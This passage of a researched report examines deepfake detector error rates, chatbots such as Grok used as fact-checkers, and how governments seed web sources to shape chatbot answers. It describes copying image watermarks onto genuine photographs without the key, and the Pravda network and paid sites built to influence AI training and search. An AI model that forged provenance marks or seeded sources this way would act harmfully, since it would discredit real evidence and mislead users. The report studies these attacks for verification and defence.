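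Detectors may be poorly suited to the faces or voices they are used on. According to *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), experts who had examined popular detectors' training data said that it consisted largely of white faces, and that detectors were more likely to label other people's faces fake. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) reports that some tools couldn't analyse a leaked recording from Cambodia, in which a former prime minister supposedly ordered an assassination, because they did not support Khmer. In Sudan, tools failed on a walkie-talkie transmission in which military leaders allegedly ordered attacks on civilians. Radio distorts voices in ways that the training recordings did not include. The analysts reported low confidence, which was much better than a confident guess.

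Even well-meant editing can set off a detector. A tool flagged a video submitted as evidence against protesters in Georgia, because parts of it were blurred and a red circle marked a key area. Wojciak and anlen report that the experts recognised these as ordinary editing. Taking the flag at face value would have helped the protesters in this case, but the same mistake could hurt victims elsewhere, since human rights groups often blur faces to protect witnesses.

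### WITNESS's cases and the TRIED benchmark

According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, some of the most advanced detectors failed to give a reliable result in 36 percent of the cases the Force had analysed since March 2023. In a third of cases, the experts also used other methods, such as reading metadata or tracing related accounts. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* puts the number of cases at over 40, so 36 percent is perhaps 15 cases.

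This figure includes every case the tools could not settle, whether or not the material was authentic, so it is not a false positive rate. Nearly two thirds of the cases were audio recordings, 31 percent were videos and only 5 percent were still images, so the figure can't be compared with the laboratory results for photographs. People also submit cases because they are hard or already disputed, so the sample doesn't represent online content as a whole. It is probably closer to the disputes that matter here, though, than a collection of celebrity portraits is.

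In May 2026, WITNESS (2026) told the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, that about a third of the cases it receives are authentic recordings that politicians or confused viewers have wrongly called AI-generated. In one case, a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own campaign speech as a deepfake, although the speech had been filmed from several angles, with a large crowd and a sign language interpreter present. The Force's experts confirmed that the speech was real but found it difficult to present evidence for this. A detector can point to traces of manipulation, but finding none doesn't prove that a recording is genuine, because a skilled forger may have left no trace it can detect.

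WITNESS drew on these cases for its TRIED (Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection) benchmark, which is a checklist rather than a scored test. It covers whether a tool works on compressed and noisy files, explains its results, suits the people who need it, performs equally well across languages and skin colours, gets regular updates, and fits in with other ways of verifying. Some questions are practical, such as whether the tool warns users when a file is unlike anything in its training data, and whether the developer withdraws the tool once nobody maintains it. Journalists can't use TRIED to find out which of two detectors makes fewer mistakes, but it could reveal that a developer has tested a product only on clean files.

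Human experts can catch some of the tools' errors. For example, anlen and Wojciak report that they spotted a false positive from their own detector in a case involving a recording of Ghana's president. But experts need to know the language and the context. Some experts decided not to watch one extremely graphic video that a human rights group had sent, and relied entirely on the tools, which happened to agree.

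### What a flag is worth

A detector's false positive rate is the share of real pictures it wrongly flags as fake. Someone who sees a flag wants to know how likely that picture is to be fake, which also depends on what share of the pictures checked were fake.

In the earlier example of 10,000 protest pictures, 500 of them fake, the detector caught 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagged only 5 percent of the real pictures, yet half of its flags were wrong. If half of the 10,000 were fake, 95 percent of the pictures flagged by the same detector would be fake. If only 1 percent were fake, about 16 percent of the flagged pictures would be fake.

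The tools in the tests above did worse than this imaginary detector on at least one of the two rates. Applying their measured rates to the same 10,000 pictures gives these results:

| Tool | Fakes caught | Real pictures flagged | Fakes flagged, of 500 | Real pictures flagged, of 9,500 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary detector | 95% | 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| FaceOnLive (Rettinger and colleagues) | 70% | 8.3% | 350 | 792 | 31% |
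| Average of ten visual detectors (Yu and colleagues) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 138 | 1,102 | 11% |
| Average of eight general models (Yu and colleagues) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 259 | 528 | 33% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (Yu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6% | 300 | 149 | 67% |

These figures are illustrative, since the rates would change with the pictures. Nobody knows the share of fakes in a live dispute, and laboratory tests cannot supply it because the testers decide how many fakes to include. The share is probably higher among pictures that people check than among all pictures of a protest. If two thirds of the checked pictures were fake, 97 percent of the hypothetical detector's flags would be right. But disputed recordings tend to be compressed and blurry, so its 5 percent error rate would be unlikely to hold.

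For a single picture, odds are easier to work with. A flag multiplies the odds that the picture is fake by the share of fakes the detector catches divided by the share of real pictures it flags. For the imaginary detector, that is 95 divided by 5, or 19. An investigator who has matched the location, found a second video and spoken to a witness might put the odds at 99 to 1 that a recording is genuine. A flag from this detector would change those odds to 99 to 19, so the recording would still be 84 percent likely to be genuine. A flag from the average visual detector in Yu and colleagues' test multiplies the odds of a fake by only 2.4, which would leave the recording nearly 98 percent likely to be genuine.

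A verdict of "real" can be even less informative. The models in Tan and colleagues' study classified every genuine photograph as real, but they did the same for 94 percent of the fakes from the best generator. Their verdict of "real" therefore barely changes the odds that an image is genuine rather than a fake from that generator. Such a model can do little to defend a genuine recording, though it will seldom discredit one by itself.

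### Trying ten tools on one picture

In a live dispute, someone who wants a photograph to be fake can keep trying detectors until one labels it fake, whereas nobody in a laboratory test is hoping for a particular result.

If ten tools each wrongly flag 5 percent of real pictures and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear a real picture is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one flags it. With twenty tools, that chance rises to about 64 percent. Testing different copies of a file gives more chances of getting a flag, since AI or Not gave different verdicts on two versions of the October 2023 photograph.

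If all ten tools made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would stay at 5 percent no matter how many were tried. Real detectors fall between this case and full independence, because image features such as heavy compression make many of them less reliable at once. Three of the five detectors in *Fusion Under Component Failure* relied on the same kind of fine detail, which compression removes.

Suppose that one real picture in ten is difficult, and that each tool wrongly flags 41 percent of the difficult pictures and 1 percent of the rest, which still averages 5 percent. The chance that at least one of the ten tools flags a randomly chosen real picture falls from 40 to about 19 percent. For a difficult picture, though, that chance is over 99 percent, and about four of the ten tools will typically flag it. The chance that three or more tools wrongly flag a randomly chosen real picture rises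 from about 1 percent to more than 8 percent. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that any tool flags a real picture but more likely that several do, which is much more persuasive than a single flag.

Tan and colleagues measured how strongly models' errors overlap, but only for fakes, since their models made no mistakes on real pictures. All four models missed 38.8 percent of the fakes, compared with the roughly 10 percent expected if their errors had been independent. Yu and colleagues found that at least three quarters of the systems they tested classified the same 37 percent of AI pictures as real. Neither result shows how much false positives overlap, but both are good reasons not to treat the results of several tools as independent evidence. Agreement between an experienced person and a tool may mean more, because the volunteers' errors matched the models' errors only weakly.

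A screenshot of one positive result doesn't show how many negative results came before it. Anyone using several tools honestly would have to choose them beforehand and publish every result.

### Forging a watermark onto a real photograph

Watermark readers very rarely find a mark in a picture that has none. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) tested two research watermarks, with the readers set to find a mark in at most one unmarked picture in a million. At that rate, checking 9,500 real protest photographs would carry less than a 1 percent chance of even one false alarm. But someone could also add the mark to a real photograph on purpose, which this calculation doesn't cover.

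Wang and colleagues copied watermarks from AI-generated pictures onto real photographs without visibly changing the photographs. The forger needs an image model and one picture that carries the mark, which anybody can get by using the generator. The forger doesn't need the secret key or access to the software that reads the mark. Without an added defence, that software accepted 98 to 100 percent of the forgeries in batches of 100 pictures. The attack worked with both the generator's own model and an older version of it.

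Someone can move one of these watermarks to another picture and it will still look valid, because the mark is in the random noise from which a generator builds a picture, and that noise doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

Wang and colleagues propose a defence, Tripwire-WM, which ties the watermark to the picture's content. The generator first makes a draft and computes a short code that summarises what the draft shows. It hides the code in a part of the noise that the watermark doesn't use, then makes the final picture. Software that checks the watermark recovers the code and compares it with the picture. If someone has copied the watermark from a picture of a kitchen onto a photograph of a bombed school, the code won't match the photograph, and the software reports a forgery.

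With this defence, the watermark readers accepted none of the marks copied onto real photographs and reported 98 to 100 percent of them as forged. They wrongly reported at most 1 percent of properly marked AI pictures as forged, including ones that Wang and colleagues had compressed or blurred. An earlier defence, SemBind, accepted up to 55 percent of such forgeries, and those it rejected appeared to have no watermark. A report of forgery would be far more useful to a photographer, because it is evidence that somebody tried to discredit the picture. It can also lead the generator's owner to the AI picture the forger took the mark from.

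The defence about doubles the time it takes to generate a picture, and only the owner, or a service trusted with the owner's secrets, can run the check. A forger who knows the design can sometimes avoid the report, although the reader still rejects the mark.

These experiments used research watermarks on Stable Diffusion models, so their success rates don't apply to SynthID or other commercial marks. They also don't show whether anyone has used such a forgery in a live dispute. In the Erbil and Pretti cases, nobody needed to forge a mark, because AI enhancement had already left a valid SynthID mark on a copy of a real picture. Tripwire-WM would presumably accept such a mark, since the generator did produce the sharpened copy and the code would match the copy's content.

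## Large studies of chatbots used as fact-checkers

Grok's answers on X are public, so researchers can collect hundreds of thousands of them and count how often people ask it whether something is true. But most of these answers date from 2025, and most concern written claims rather than pictures.

### How often people ask, and how many see the answer

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected the English-language fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity's bot between February and September 2025. The total differs between versions of the paper. An early version had almost 1.4 million requests, according to Indicator, while the February 2026 version had 1,671,841 and the latest, from September 2026, has 1,555,275. Wack and Warren (2026) cite the latest figure in *Fact-check? True!*, their own study of Grok. In the February 2026 version, fact-checking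 requests made up 7.6 percent of everything people asked the two bots.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) took a random sample of 169,137 exchanges in all languages from Grok's first three months on X and classed 17.8 percent as requests to verify something. More than half of the questions were in languages other than English.

Few people see a typical answer. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, and 77 percent of the users in the sample asked Grok only one question. A wrong answer therefore usually does little damage unless someone copies it, as happened with the screenshot about the sleeping soldiers in Los Angeles.

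Grok's advantage over Community Notes is speed. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok replied within about three minutes, while the first Community Note to appear under a post took a median of 21 hours. For 86 percent of the posts that eventually got a visible note, someone had asked Grok before the note appeared.

### Agreement with fact-checkers, and between chatbots

To measure accuracy, Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate posts as true, false or uncertain. In the latest version, which covers 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time.

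Professional fact-checkers disagreed with each other on about two ratings in five, and by this measure Grok was about as close to a fact-checker as another fact-checker was. If the three labels were equally common, guessing would match a fact-checker only a third of the time. Grok's result doesn't make it an adequate replacement, though. Two professionals may differ over whether a vague claim is false or merely uncertain, while a chatbot may say that a photograph from Gaza was taken in Yemen, and an agreement rate counts both simply as disagreements.

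The results in the February version were less favorable to the chatbots. On 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 percent of the time. With a sample this small, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Renault and colleagues also found that versions of Grok available to developers agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot on X, which was the version most people encountered.

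The two bots gave the same rating to only 52.6 percent of the posts that both had checked. For 13.6 percent, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. Someone who dislikes the first verdict therefore has a fair chance of getting one they prefer by asking another bot.

Someone who wants a different answer may get one by asking the same chatbot again. DFRLab examined about 130,000 posts that Grok wrote about the war between Israel and Iran from 12 to 15 June 2025, nearly half of them on misinformation and verification. Some concerned an AI-made video of a wrecked airport. The uploader had challenged doubters to ask Grok, but when he tagged Grok himself, its reply contradicted him. Other users then asked about the video, and Grok answered 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of the answers said the video showed damage in Tel Aviv. Other answers placed the airport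 in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute.

Grok's inconsistency helped a fake video in that case, and it could equally help someone discredit a genuine one by asking about it until Grok calls it fabricated. However, in more than 170 answers about a rumour that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent, Grok consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

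### Party and belief

The February version of *@Grok Is This True?* reports that users who asked Grok for fact checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of both parties questioned posts by Republicans more often. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters had done in earlier research.

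Renault and colleagues then tested how the answers affect people's beliefs, in a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans. Chatbot fact checks changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact checks have in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew the check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

So people do listen to these answers, which is good only when the answers are right. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), cites earlier experimental evidence that inaccurate or poorly justified fact checks can make people worse at judging headlines. The partisan response to Grok suggests that even a correct verdict may fail to persuade people who distrust the chatbot's owner or its usual audience.

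### Half of the doubted posts were judged true

Misinformation researchers mostly study how many people believe false things. Wack and Warren studied the opposite mistake, doubting something true, as when people take a genuine recording for a fake. They drew a random tenth of the replies to posts on X in January and February 2026 that asked Grok a question such as "is this true", 47,899 in all. The Iranian crackdown and the Minneapolis shootings took place in those months.

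Excluding deleted posts and replies left 29,294 posts that people had publicly doubted. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and rated 51.4 percent of those true. For posts about war and geopolitics, the share was 50.8 percent. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it therefore rated doubted posts true about as often as false.

The study's weak point is its reliance on Grok's verdicts. Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge 600 cases separately. Where it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones, and correcting for the disagreements gives a true share of 50.2 percent. But two chatbots that read the same web pages can make the same mistakes. Grok also gave a mixed answer on a fifth of the posts it answered. A model classed about a quarter of the questions as mockery or as no real question, and leaving those out raises the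 true share slightly, to 53.2 percent.

Only 5 percent of the answered questions were about whether an image or video was authentic, while 90 percent were about whether a stated fact was true. That 5 percent is around 1,500 questions in a one-in-ten sample, or roughly 15,000 over two months. The real number is probably higher, because the search covered only the phrases "is this true", "is this correct" and "fact-check this". Someone who suspects a video is fake is more likely to ask "is this real?" or "is this AI?", and the search would miss those questions unless they also contained one of its three phrases.

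The answers also gave readers little to check. Thirty percent named a source or included a link, 60 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave only a verdict.

### When a system can only debunk

Only 3.3 percent of the doubted posts had a visible Community Note, and 90 percent of those that Grok judged true had no note, visible or not. A rule partly explains the lack of notes on true posts.

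Anyone who writes a note must classify the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". If enough raters who usually disagree find the note helpful, it gets "Helpful" status and appears under the post. Wack and Warren read the scoring program that X publishes and found that both rules for granting this status skip every note marked "not misleading", however people rate it. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the doubted posts, more than a quarter of all the notes there, and X displayed none of them.

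In March 2022 X stopped assigning any status to notes vouching for posts, because raters often said that the post didn't need a note. It later restored the other statuses but not "Helpful", though it says in its documentation that it plans to. X's reason applies less to the posts in this study, because someone had already questioned each of them in public. Raters marked the vouching notes helpful more often than the critical ones (61 percent of ratings, compared with 50 percent).

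Those ratings don't prove that the notes were right. Contributors wrote almost as many vouching notes on posts that Grok judged false (1,037) as on posts it judged true (1,046), and raters slightly preferred the notes on the posts judged false. A change to the rule would have to keep bad endorsements out.

Suppose a witness posts a genuine video of soldiers beating a prisoner, and people reply that it is AI-generated. Contributors can attach a note to a reply that makes the false accusation, but they can't display one under the video saying that three news agencies have confirmed it. They would have to debunk each accusation separately, and notes on replies are extremely rare (of 5,384 doubted replies in the original sample, one had a visible note). Viewers who see no note under the video can't tell whether people have checked it and found it genuine or nobody has checked it.

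Professional fact-checkers also rarely rate claims "true". Wack and Warren found that only 8 percent of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations did so. That figure understates how often fact-checkers defend genuine pictures, because they may do it by rating the accusation false, as Lead Stories did with the Afghanistan claim about the sleeping soldiers. This works if the accusation is prominent enough for a newsroom to notice, but a video that a few hundred people quietly dismiss will probably get no article.

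AI may speed up debunking without filling this gap. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built a program that published 1,614 Community Notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Raters across the political spectrum preferred them to human notes. But X offered the program only posts that enough users had flagged as potentially misleading, and the program's notes had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Indicator reports a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou in which note writing, ratings and requests all fell below the expected trend in the three months after Grok's arrival. If people are turning to Grok instead, they get corrections faster, but few people see them, whereas everyone who views a post can see its Community Note.

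### Answers that somebody else has already written

DeVerna and colleagues, a team led from Stanford, tested how much chatbots depend on existing fact checks. They gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024, and asked the models to rate them on the same six-step scale. They scored the answers with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, it combines the share of the model's uses that were correct with the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matched, then averages the six results.

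Standard models without web search scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but made Google's models slightly worse, apparently because they seldom found anything useful. With search, GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46 percent of its answers, so part of its success came from finding the published answer.

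The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles. Scores rose by an average of 233 percent, and the best reached 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that chatbots mainly lack the right information, rather than the ability to reason about it. The test only partly supports this conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the right summary was among the six supplied 98 percent of the time. A model could do very well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict, without weighing witness statements or comparing a ridge with a satellite picture.

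The claims were also old by the time of the test. Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center points out in *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* that models could do worse on breaking news. In the first hours after a killing, a chatbot has no fact check to look up, and if the footage is genuine, fact-checkers may never publish one.

Full Fact's trial came closer to those conditions. From February 2026 its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing their own article, and again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. By a count of the published list, in about half of the 33 pre-publication errors a chatbot accepted fakes or fiction as real, and in about ten it assigned real footage to the wrong place or event. Only one of the 33 involved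 a chatbot calling genuine footage AI-generated, and that footage was of the market fire in the United Arab Emirates.

Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims they expect to be false, so the trial gave chatbots few chances to reject genuine recordings and can't show that they rarely do so. Full Fact also doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. OpenAI objected that the testers had used a developer connection instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to posts instead of the picture files. The second objection matters because a model that can't open a link has to guess from the words around it, though users who paste in links may have the same problem.

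### Newer models and pictures

Models released in 2026 make fewer factual mistakes in some tests, but the differences between companies are large. *NewsBench* (2026) put 3,135 questions about the news to four of them and checked their text answers. GPT-5.5 made at least one false claim in 8.9 percent of its answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6 percent and Grok 4.3 in 42.9 percent. Grok's rate was high partly because its answers were long, averaging 19 checkable claims each. Of those claims, 3.6 percent were false, compared with 3.1 percent for Gemini and 0.85 percent for GPT-5.5.

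*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful recent test for pictures. The researchers showed models 1,527 images without captions and asked whether the situation in each was factual, regardless of who or what had made the image. The right answer was yes for 377 of them. The researchers ran some models twice, once on the image alone and once with tools for web search, reverse image search and image comparison. They blocked fact-checking websites, so the models had to find other evidence, much as they would when a story is new.

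| Model | True images accepted | False images rejected | Right verdict with sufficient grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, image only | 85.9% | 45.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5, image only | 79.6% | 72.2% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 83.8% | 72.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, image only | 28.7% | 96.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 29.7% | 95.1% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, image only | 71.6% | 79.7% | 9.1% |
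| Gemini 3.7 Flash, with tools | 84.4% | 78.8% | 42.9% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was much better than GPT-5.2 at rejecting false images, but it also rejected 20 percent of true ones, up from 14 percent. The improvement in overall accuracy hides this added harm to genuine evidence. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected more than 70 percent of the true images, while the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026, rejected 28 percent.

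These figures are not false positive rates for photographs, because 233 of the 377 true images were AI-generated illustrations of real situations, and a model may have rejected some of them for looking synthetic. In the *WildAIGC-Bench* tests, the best recent models rarely flagged real pictures when asked only whether AI had made them. Deciding whether the scene is true is harder, and that is usually what somebody asking about a bombed school wants to know.

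Video is harder still. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with web search on 222 manipulated videos. GPT-5.5 did best, but fully explained the manipulation in only 43 percent of the videos and 4 percent of the face swaps. The researchers had kept only videos whose manipulation GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could not detect visually. They included no genuine videos, so the test can't measure how often a model would wrongly call real footage manipulated.

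In the picture test, the models improved most clearly in the reasons they gave. GPT-5.5 reached a correct verdict and supported it with sufficient grounds in fewer than 4 percent of cases when it had only the image, and in half of cases when it had tools. If it wrongly rejects a picture and cites a source, the photographer can at least check that source. Search doesn't help every model, though. Without special training, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B accepted 79 percent of the true images when it had no tools, but 51 percent when it had the same tools as GPT-5.5. Training on examples of good investigations raised the second figure to 76 percent, and further training on selected decisions from the model's own investigations raised it to 80 percent.

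## Audits of how states shape the sources chatbots draw on

A government can affect a chatbot's answers without access to the chatbot. Companies train chatbots on huge amounts of text from the web, and a government that controls its country's media writes or approves much of the online text about it. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can also draw on new pages. OpenAI uses separate programs to collect pages, GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search, according to NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026).

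Text collected for training affects only later models, and outsiders can rarely trace an answer back to it. But a page that a search engine has just indexed can appear in an answer the same day, often with a link.

### State media in the training data

The fullest evidence on training is in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a Nature article that combines six studies. The first five studies concern China, where the researchers could identify specific texts that the state had promoted. They used 530,694 newspaper articles they traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

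Study 1 searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from the web archive Common Crawl. It counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences that human readers would usually conclude text had been copied. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents (1.64 percent) matched, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, between 3 and 24 percent matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a company that excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

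Companies don't publish what they train commercial models on, so in study 2 the researchers tested what the models had memorised. They took 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state material and gave several GPT and Claude models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases almost word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models had seen such text, though not that the text had changed their answers about politics.

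Study 3 tested that directly on Llama 2, a small open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese text. The researchers trained copies of it further on one of three collections: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or general Chinese web pages. They then asked 144 questions about China in Chinese and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 percent of the answers were more favourable. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China is a democratic country, while a copy trained on the same number of general web pages still answered that it is an autocracy.

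Study 3 supports a causal claim about Llama because the researchers chose the text themselves and compared it with similar text. It is weaker evidence about commercial models because the copies of Llama were trained on the state material last, and text used late in training probably affects a model more. Waight and colleagues call the result a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely their training process resembles commercial training.

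Study 4 compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated so that the judges couldn't tell which was which. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers about China. On average, 75.3 percent of them picked the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. With an AI model as the judge, the figure for China was 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. These percentages show how often the answer to the Chinese-language question was judged more favourable, but not by how much.

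Study 5 repeated the comparison with questions that real people had asked online about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same pattern. Together the two audits show that changing the language of a question changes the answer, but they don't show why. State media in the training data would explain it, but so would people generally writing more favorably about China in Chinese, or something the companies did later in training.

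Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. The researchers asked four models about each country in its own language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. In the countries with the freest media, there was little difference, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical. This is a correlation, and countries with controlled media differ from others in many ways. However, the pattern disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China instead, which makes a general quirk of the languages a less likely explanation. Russia, Iran and Myanmar are not among the 37 countries.

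Waight and colleagues concede that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results taken together. That seems reasonable, though the size of the effect in any commercial model is still unknown. They ran most of the tests between 2023 and early 2025, on models that companies have since replaced, but they report replicating studies 2, 4 and 6 on the newest models available when the article came out.

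They also think most of this influence has been unintentional. State outlets often publish free of charge, while many independent newspapers charge readers or, like The New York Times, are suing to keep their articles out of training data. A ministry that wants only to persuade its own citizens can therefore supply much of the training data about its country for a foreign company's model.

### The Pravda network and data voids

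Russia is the usual example of a state that deliberately tries to influence chatbots. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024 but seems to attract few readers, and one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

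That remark appears in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), an audit by the news-rating company NewsGuard. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to The Decoder, the chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 percent and gave no clear answer in the rest.

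Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) published much lower figures in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern, and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8 percent), but used it to support the claim in only four of them.

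All 34 citations came in answers to the ten narrowest questions, which closely followed specific Pravda stories. The three questions about famous, widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly data voids, where the chatbot uses what is there because its search finds nothing better.

The two audits' results differ partly because they asked different questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, publishing neither the full set nor its scoring rules, and counting claims as repeated even when a chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. NewsGuard did report debunked answers separately, so the last criticism must concern how it scored mixed answers, which nobody can check without the rules. The lower figures also have a weakness, because the 8 percent average hides how often Copilot cited the Pravda network.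 Copilot gave 80 answers to the narrow questions and accounted for nearly all the Pravda citations, so it must have cited the network in roughly 40 percent of those answers. It may have improved since then. In an informal test by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), Copilot and ChatGPT rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers.

Data voids and deliberate seeding can both contribute to the same answer. A void explains why a chatbot used a bad page, and seeding may explain why the page was there. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how the Russian operation Storm-1516 spreads a story through so many fringe sites that it eventually turns up in searches. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the Pravda network targets voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.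 But republishing so widely will fill many voids even if the network doesn't target them.

The remedy depends on whether the main problem is hostile websites or missing information. Companies can block hostile websites, but where information is missing, blocking leaves the chatbot with nothing to draw on until somebody publishes reliable pages. A killing in a region that journalists can't enter is a data void from the start, and the government involved can fill it with fewer than 150 websites.

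### Governments that pay for influence

Public records show that Israel has paid a company to influence chatbots. American law requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered its work for Israel in 2025. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes the firm's promise of "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations".

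The firm set up at least 11 websites, all of which state that they act for Israel. Parscale confirmed the aim to the Washington Examiner. The newspaper's article *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* also quotes his defence that he is correcting false claims spread by Iran and careless news outlets.

A later filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October 2026. Drop Site News puts the total at $46.5 million. But the amount spent on chatbots is unknown, because the filing describes the payments as "Digital Advertising" in a campaign against antisemitism and the original contract also covered advertising to the general public.

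It is also unclear how well the work succeeds. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. When Drop Site News later asked chatbots whether military and technological cooperation with Israel benefits the United States, Perplexity, Gemini and Copilot used some of the sites as sources, according to NoonPost, which is openly hostile to Israel. Common Crawl, the archive behind CulturaX, captured pages from the network 912 times in the first half of 2026. That makes the pages available for training, but doesn't show that any company used them.

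A second American firm, the advertising agency Piro, distributes the work of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy on Israel's behalf. The institute published more than 100 articles in less than a month, and 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (2026) describes them as AI-written. Many have a question as their title, such as whether Israel is deliberately starving Gaza, followed by short findings that a chatbot can easily extract. One of the articles filed with the Justice Department, *How Gaza-War Headlines Name the Agent of Violence* (2026), analyses 1,976 headlines and looks like academic research.

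Politico found that ChatGPT and Perplexity repeatedly cited the institute in answers to neutral questions. When Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, ran similar tests on ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, none of them cited it. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, says the firm puts "accurate, sourced facts into the public record". A month earlier, he had advertised the firm's ability to shape chatbots' answers, according to Responsible Statecraft.

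Neither firm controls a chatbot, so this is gaming. Anyone can use the same techniques, including human rights groups. NoonPost describes an academic experiment with about 10,000 queries in which adding statistics, quotations and references to a page made it up to 40 percent more visible in AI answers. The records are also weak evidence of which governments do this most. Israel's contractors appear in them because they registered, and a government that uses unregistered fronts would not appear.

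### What a search finds after a shooting

None of these audits tested whether chatbots judge genuine recordings to be authentic. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable answers were to a government, the two Pravda audits measured whether chatbots repeated false claims, and the journalists recorded which sites chatbots cited. The closest link to evidence of abuse is a Clock Tower X article about Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl whom the Israeli military killed in 2024. Drop Site News reports that the article casts doubt on the killing, but the outlet's chatbot tests described above concerned cooperation with Israel, not her death.

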